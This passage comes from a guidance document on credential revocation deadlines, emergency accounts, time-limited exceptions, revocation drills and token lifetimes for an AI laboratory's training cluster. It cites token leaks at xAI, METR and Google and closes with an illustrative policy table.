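The revocation deadline should run from the moment anyone reports a theft, including an outsider or an automatic scanner. If it runs from the moment the owner reads the report, a warning can sit in one employee's inbox for two months, as one did at xAI, without anyone missing the deadline.

Anyone who finds an exposed token on GitHub or Hugging Face, two of the platforms that AI developers use most, can now ask the platform to revoke it rather than only send a warning, even if the token belongs to someone else. GitHub (2026) extended its service in March to tokens that applications obtain through OAuth. Hugging Face accepts many tokens at once, revokes them everywhere and emails their owners. It sends the same reply whether or not a token exists, so a thief cannot use the service to test guesses. The risk of abuse is small because the sender needs the full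 token, and anyone who has that could do more harm by using it than by revoking it.

The laboratory can also use these services itself. When an administrator revokes a Hugging Face token, the revocation applies to only one organization, but sending the token to the public revocation service cancels it completely.

If staff know that credentials were stolen but not exactly which ones, they have to choose how many to revoke. In February, GitHub (2026) added tools for revoking credentials across a whole company and for temporarily blocking single sign-on for everyone except the account's owners. In August, it added a narrower option that lets a company, for example, delete one user's access tokens without touching that user's SSH keys (GitHub, *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type*, 2026). If one laptop has malware, revoking all of its user's credentials is a sensible first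 step. If a whole secrets manager may be compromised, picking out individual tokens would take too long.

A deadline also limits how services may check credentials. Suppose the deadline is 15 minutes, and staff need five minutes to open a report and five to confirm it and revoke the token. That leaves five minutes for the revocation to reach the services. A storage service that caches replies from the issuer for 30 minutes cannot meet the deadline, however quickly staff work. A self-contained token that no service checks with the issuer will work until it expires, whatever the deadline.

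METR escalates security alerts that nobody has resolved within 12 hours. Twelve hours may be reasonable for most alerts, but it is too slow for a stolen key with wide permissions, which an attacker can use within seconds. When METR traced its stolen key, it immediately revoked all the researcher's access and replaced every credential on the exposed machine. The attacker had also added an SSH key to the machine to return later. A revocation deadline should therefore cover any credentials the attacker created as well as the one reported stolen.

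### Emergency accounts

An emergency account lets a few trusted people log in when the normal sign-in service is down. Without one, an outage could leave staff unable to revoke a stolen key or repair the service that issues new ones. Engineers often call this a "break-glass" account, although GitHub uses the term for its emergency revocation tools.

The account must not depend on anything that could fail along with the normal service. If its password is in a password manager that uses the laboratory's single sign-on, nobody can retrieve the password when single sign-on is down. A hardware security key that the system checks directly is better, with a second key in another building in case of loss or fire. The laboratory should also store printed instructions with the keys, since its online manual may require the same sign-on.

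Emergency accounts are attractive to attackers because they are long-lived and powerful. They need permission to revoke credentials, disable accounts and restart the issuer, but not to read model weights or training data. Every login should alert several people, and staff should replace the credential after each use. In a Kubernetes cluster, the emergency certificate should not belong to the "system:masters" group, because certificates in that group are hard to revoke.

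GitHub's option to block everyone except the account's owners creates a similar dependence. A laboratory with only one owner could lose control if that person were unreachable or had their account stolen, so it needs at least two. The owners' credentials also need more protection than anyone else's.

### Exceptions with an end date

Some software cannot renew its credentials, so people will quietly break a policy that allows no exceptions. Tarleton lets managers or its chief information security officer approve exceptions and requires the responsible staff to document them. The record for a credential should name its owner, the reason for the exception, the extra limits on what the credential can do, and the date the exception ends. If the platform allows it, the laboratory should set the credential to expire on that date so that nobody has to remember to revoke it.

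End dates stop exceptions from accumulating. If a laboratory grants 40 exceptions a year and none expire, it will have 200 after five years. If each expires after six months unless renewed, and owners renew half of them each time, an exception lasts a year on average and the laboratory has about 40 at any time. A manager can realistically review 40, and repeated renewals show which software most needs replacing.

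GitHub's exemption for administrators is harder to justify as a permanent arrangement. GitHub recommends it for companies that use certain automated systems to manage users, or whose automation still depends on personal tokens, because enforcing the limit on token lifetimes could interrupt those systems. But administrators' tokens are among the most valuable to a thief. A laboratory that needs the exemption should set a date for moving those systems to another kind of credential, and remove the exemption once they have moved.

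### Revocation drills

A drill tests whether the laboratory can meet its deadline. Staff create a test credential with harmless permissions and have a program use it once a second from several locations. Someone then reports it as stolen, at a time the people on duty do not know in advance. The organizers record when the report arrived, when someone opened it, when someone revoked the credential and when a service last accepted it.

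Suppose the report arrives at 2:00 a.m., an engineer opens it at 2:21 and revokes the credential at 2:29, and the last service stops accepting it at 2:34. The process takes 34 minutes, more than twice a 15-minute deadline. Notifying the services faster could save at most five minutes, so the laboratory should first improve how it wakes the engineer. Letting software revoke the credential automatically would save even more time.

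A few successful drills are weak evidence of reliability. If a laboratory meets its revocation deadline in four quarterly drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The drills are valuable mainly because they reveal slow steps. Software can test the technical part every night without waking anyone, and 59 successes in a row would show with the same confidence that the failure rate was below 5%. These tests miss failures by people, so the laboratory still needs the drills as well.

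At least once a year, staff should practise revoking a large group of credentials and logging in with the emergency account while the normal sign-in service is switched off. A test cluster is the safest place for this. Staff can also test how departures are handled by closing a dummy employee's account and checking the next day whether any of its tokens still work.

### Should every credential be short-lived?

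A laboratory could require every credential to be short-lived. The best argument for this rule is that owners often take far longer than an hour to notice a theft, as METR did.

The rule also assumes that a thief does less harm in less time. The expected loss from a theft can be written as A + R × W, where A is the damage done in the first few minutes, R is the further loss per day and W is the expected exposure window in days. A shorter lifetime reduces W, which helps when R is large, as with stolen computing (about $29,000 in the METR theft). It hardly matters when a thief copies the model weights within minutes. But a shorter lifetime can still prevent the whole loss if the thief finds the token, for example in a public dataset, only after it has expired.

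A one-hour token lifetime helps against theft only if the thief cannot obtain another token, and a thief who controls the machine often can. Some credentials also cannot be short-lived, because every renewal chain depends on a long-lived key or a device that holds one. The emergency account needs a long-lived credential too, because it has to work when nothing can be renewed.

The main alternative is to set each lifetime according to potential harm and detection delay. IDPro, an association of identity professionals, partly supports this approach. It considers real-time, risk-based revocation ideal, and the choice of lifetime especially important for organizations without it. The NIST draft also lets token lifetimes depend on an organization's ability to detect and revoke.

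Under this rule, a laboratory willing to lose $1,000 on average in a theft like METR's should set a lifetime of 2 × $1,000 ÷ $29,000 per day, or about 1 hour 40 minutes, because the average window for a short-lived credential is about half its lifetime. For a key with a $100 daily spending cap, the same calculation gives 20 days, although the approximation is poor at that length if detection takes about three weeks.

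However, owners often misjudge the harm a stolen credential could do. METR put keys to public models in the second-lowest of its four sensitivity categories. That rating reflected the data the keys could reveal but not the computing power a thief could use. METR also found sensitive results in a database that was supposed to contain only less sensitive ones. In Google's case, the harm old keys could do grew after their owners had published them.

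Detection delays are equally uncertain, and a wrong guess adds far more exposure to a 90-day key than to a one-day key. Assessing 5,000 credentials at 15 minutes each would also take 1,250 hours, and the results would soon be out of date.

The better policy is to make short lifetimes the default wherever software can renew the credential, without assessing each one. The laboratory can then assess potential harm and detection delay for the much smaller number of credentials that have to last longer, and use the results to set their lifetimes, permissions, spending caps and monitoring.

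### An illustrative policy for 1,000 machines

The table applies this approach to the 30-day training run and the model API that follows it. Its numbers are illustrative, not a standard, and assume that software handles most renewals and that someone is on duty at all hours. The laboratory bans service-account key files on the machines because platform tokens can replace them.

| Credential | Maximum lifetime | Renewal | Revocation deadline | Reason |
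|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's SSH certificate | 10 hours | Engineer signs in each morning with a security key | 15 minutes, including open sessions | Covers a working day |
| Platform token | 1 hour | Cluster software replaces it; the job rereads the file | 15 minutes to stop the job; copies expire within the hour | A thief can exchange it for other tokens |
| Token for public training data | 1 hour | Renewal program, with 30 minutes left | None before expiry | Revoking the shared role could stop every machine |
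| Token for saving checkpoints | 1 hour | Renewal program exchanges the platform token | 15 minutes | Can add checkpoints but not download or replace them |
| Token for restarting from a checkpoint | 30 minutes | Issued again only for another restart | 15 minutes | Can download model weights |
| Signed storage link | 1 hour | Data-loading program creates a new one | 1 hour | Opens a single file |
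| Tracker API key | 31 days, as an exception | None | 1 hour | Old logging software cannot renew it |
| Server certificate | 45 days | Software installs a new key pair every 30 days | 1 hour to replace the key and request revocation | Browsers may not learn of the revocation |
| Customer's API key | 90 days | Customer switches between two keys | 15 minutes after confirming theft | Many customers replace keys by hand; a spending cap limits losses |
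| Token-signing key | 30 days | Software replaces it, with an overlap | 15 minutes | A thief can forge tokens for every machine |
| Emergency login | 1 year, or until used | Two people replace it | 15 minutes | Must work when the issuer is down |

The laboratory keeps the restart token separate because a thief could copy the weights before a 30-minute lifetime or a 15-minute revocation deadline ended the access. Keeping that token off all machines during normal training is much safer, but this depends on a model store that can let machines add checkpoints without letting them read any. If the store cannot do this, the laboratory could save checkpoints to its own storage first and have one well-protected machine upload them.

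The tracker key is the only exception in the table. The training team owns it, and it permits only this run's progress reports. When the run finishes on day 30, the team disables the run's service account, revokes the tracker key and checks the next day that both the tracker and the model store refuse the old credentials. If the run isn't finished on day 30, the team has one day left to ask for an extension.
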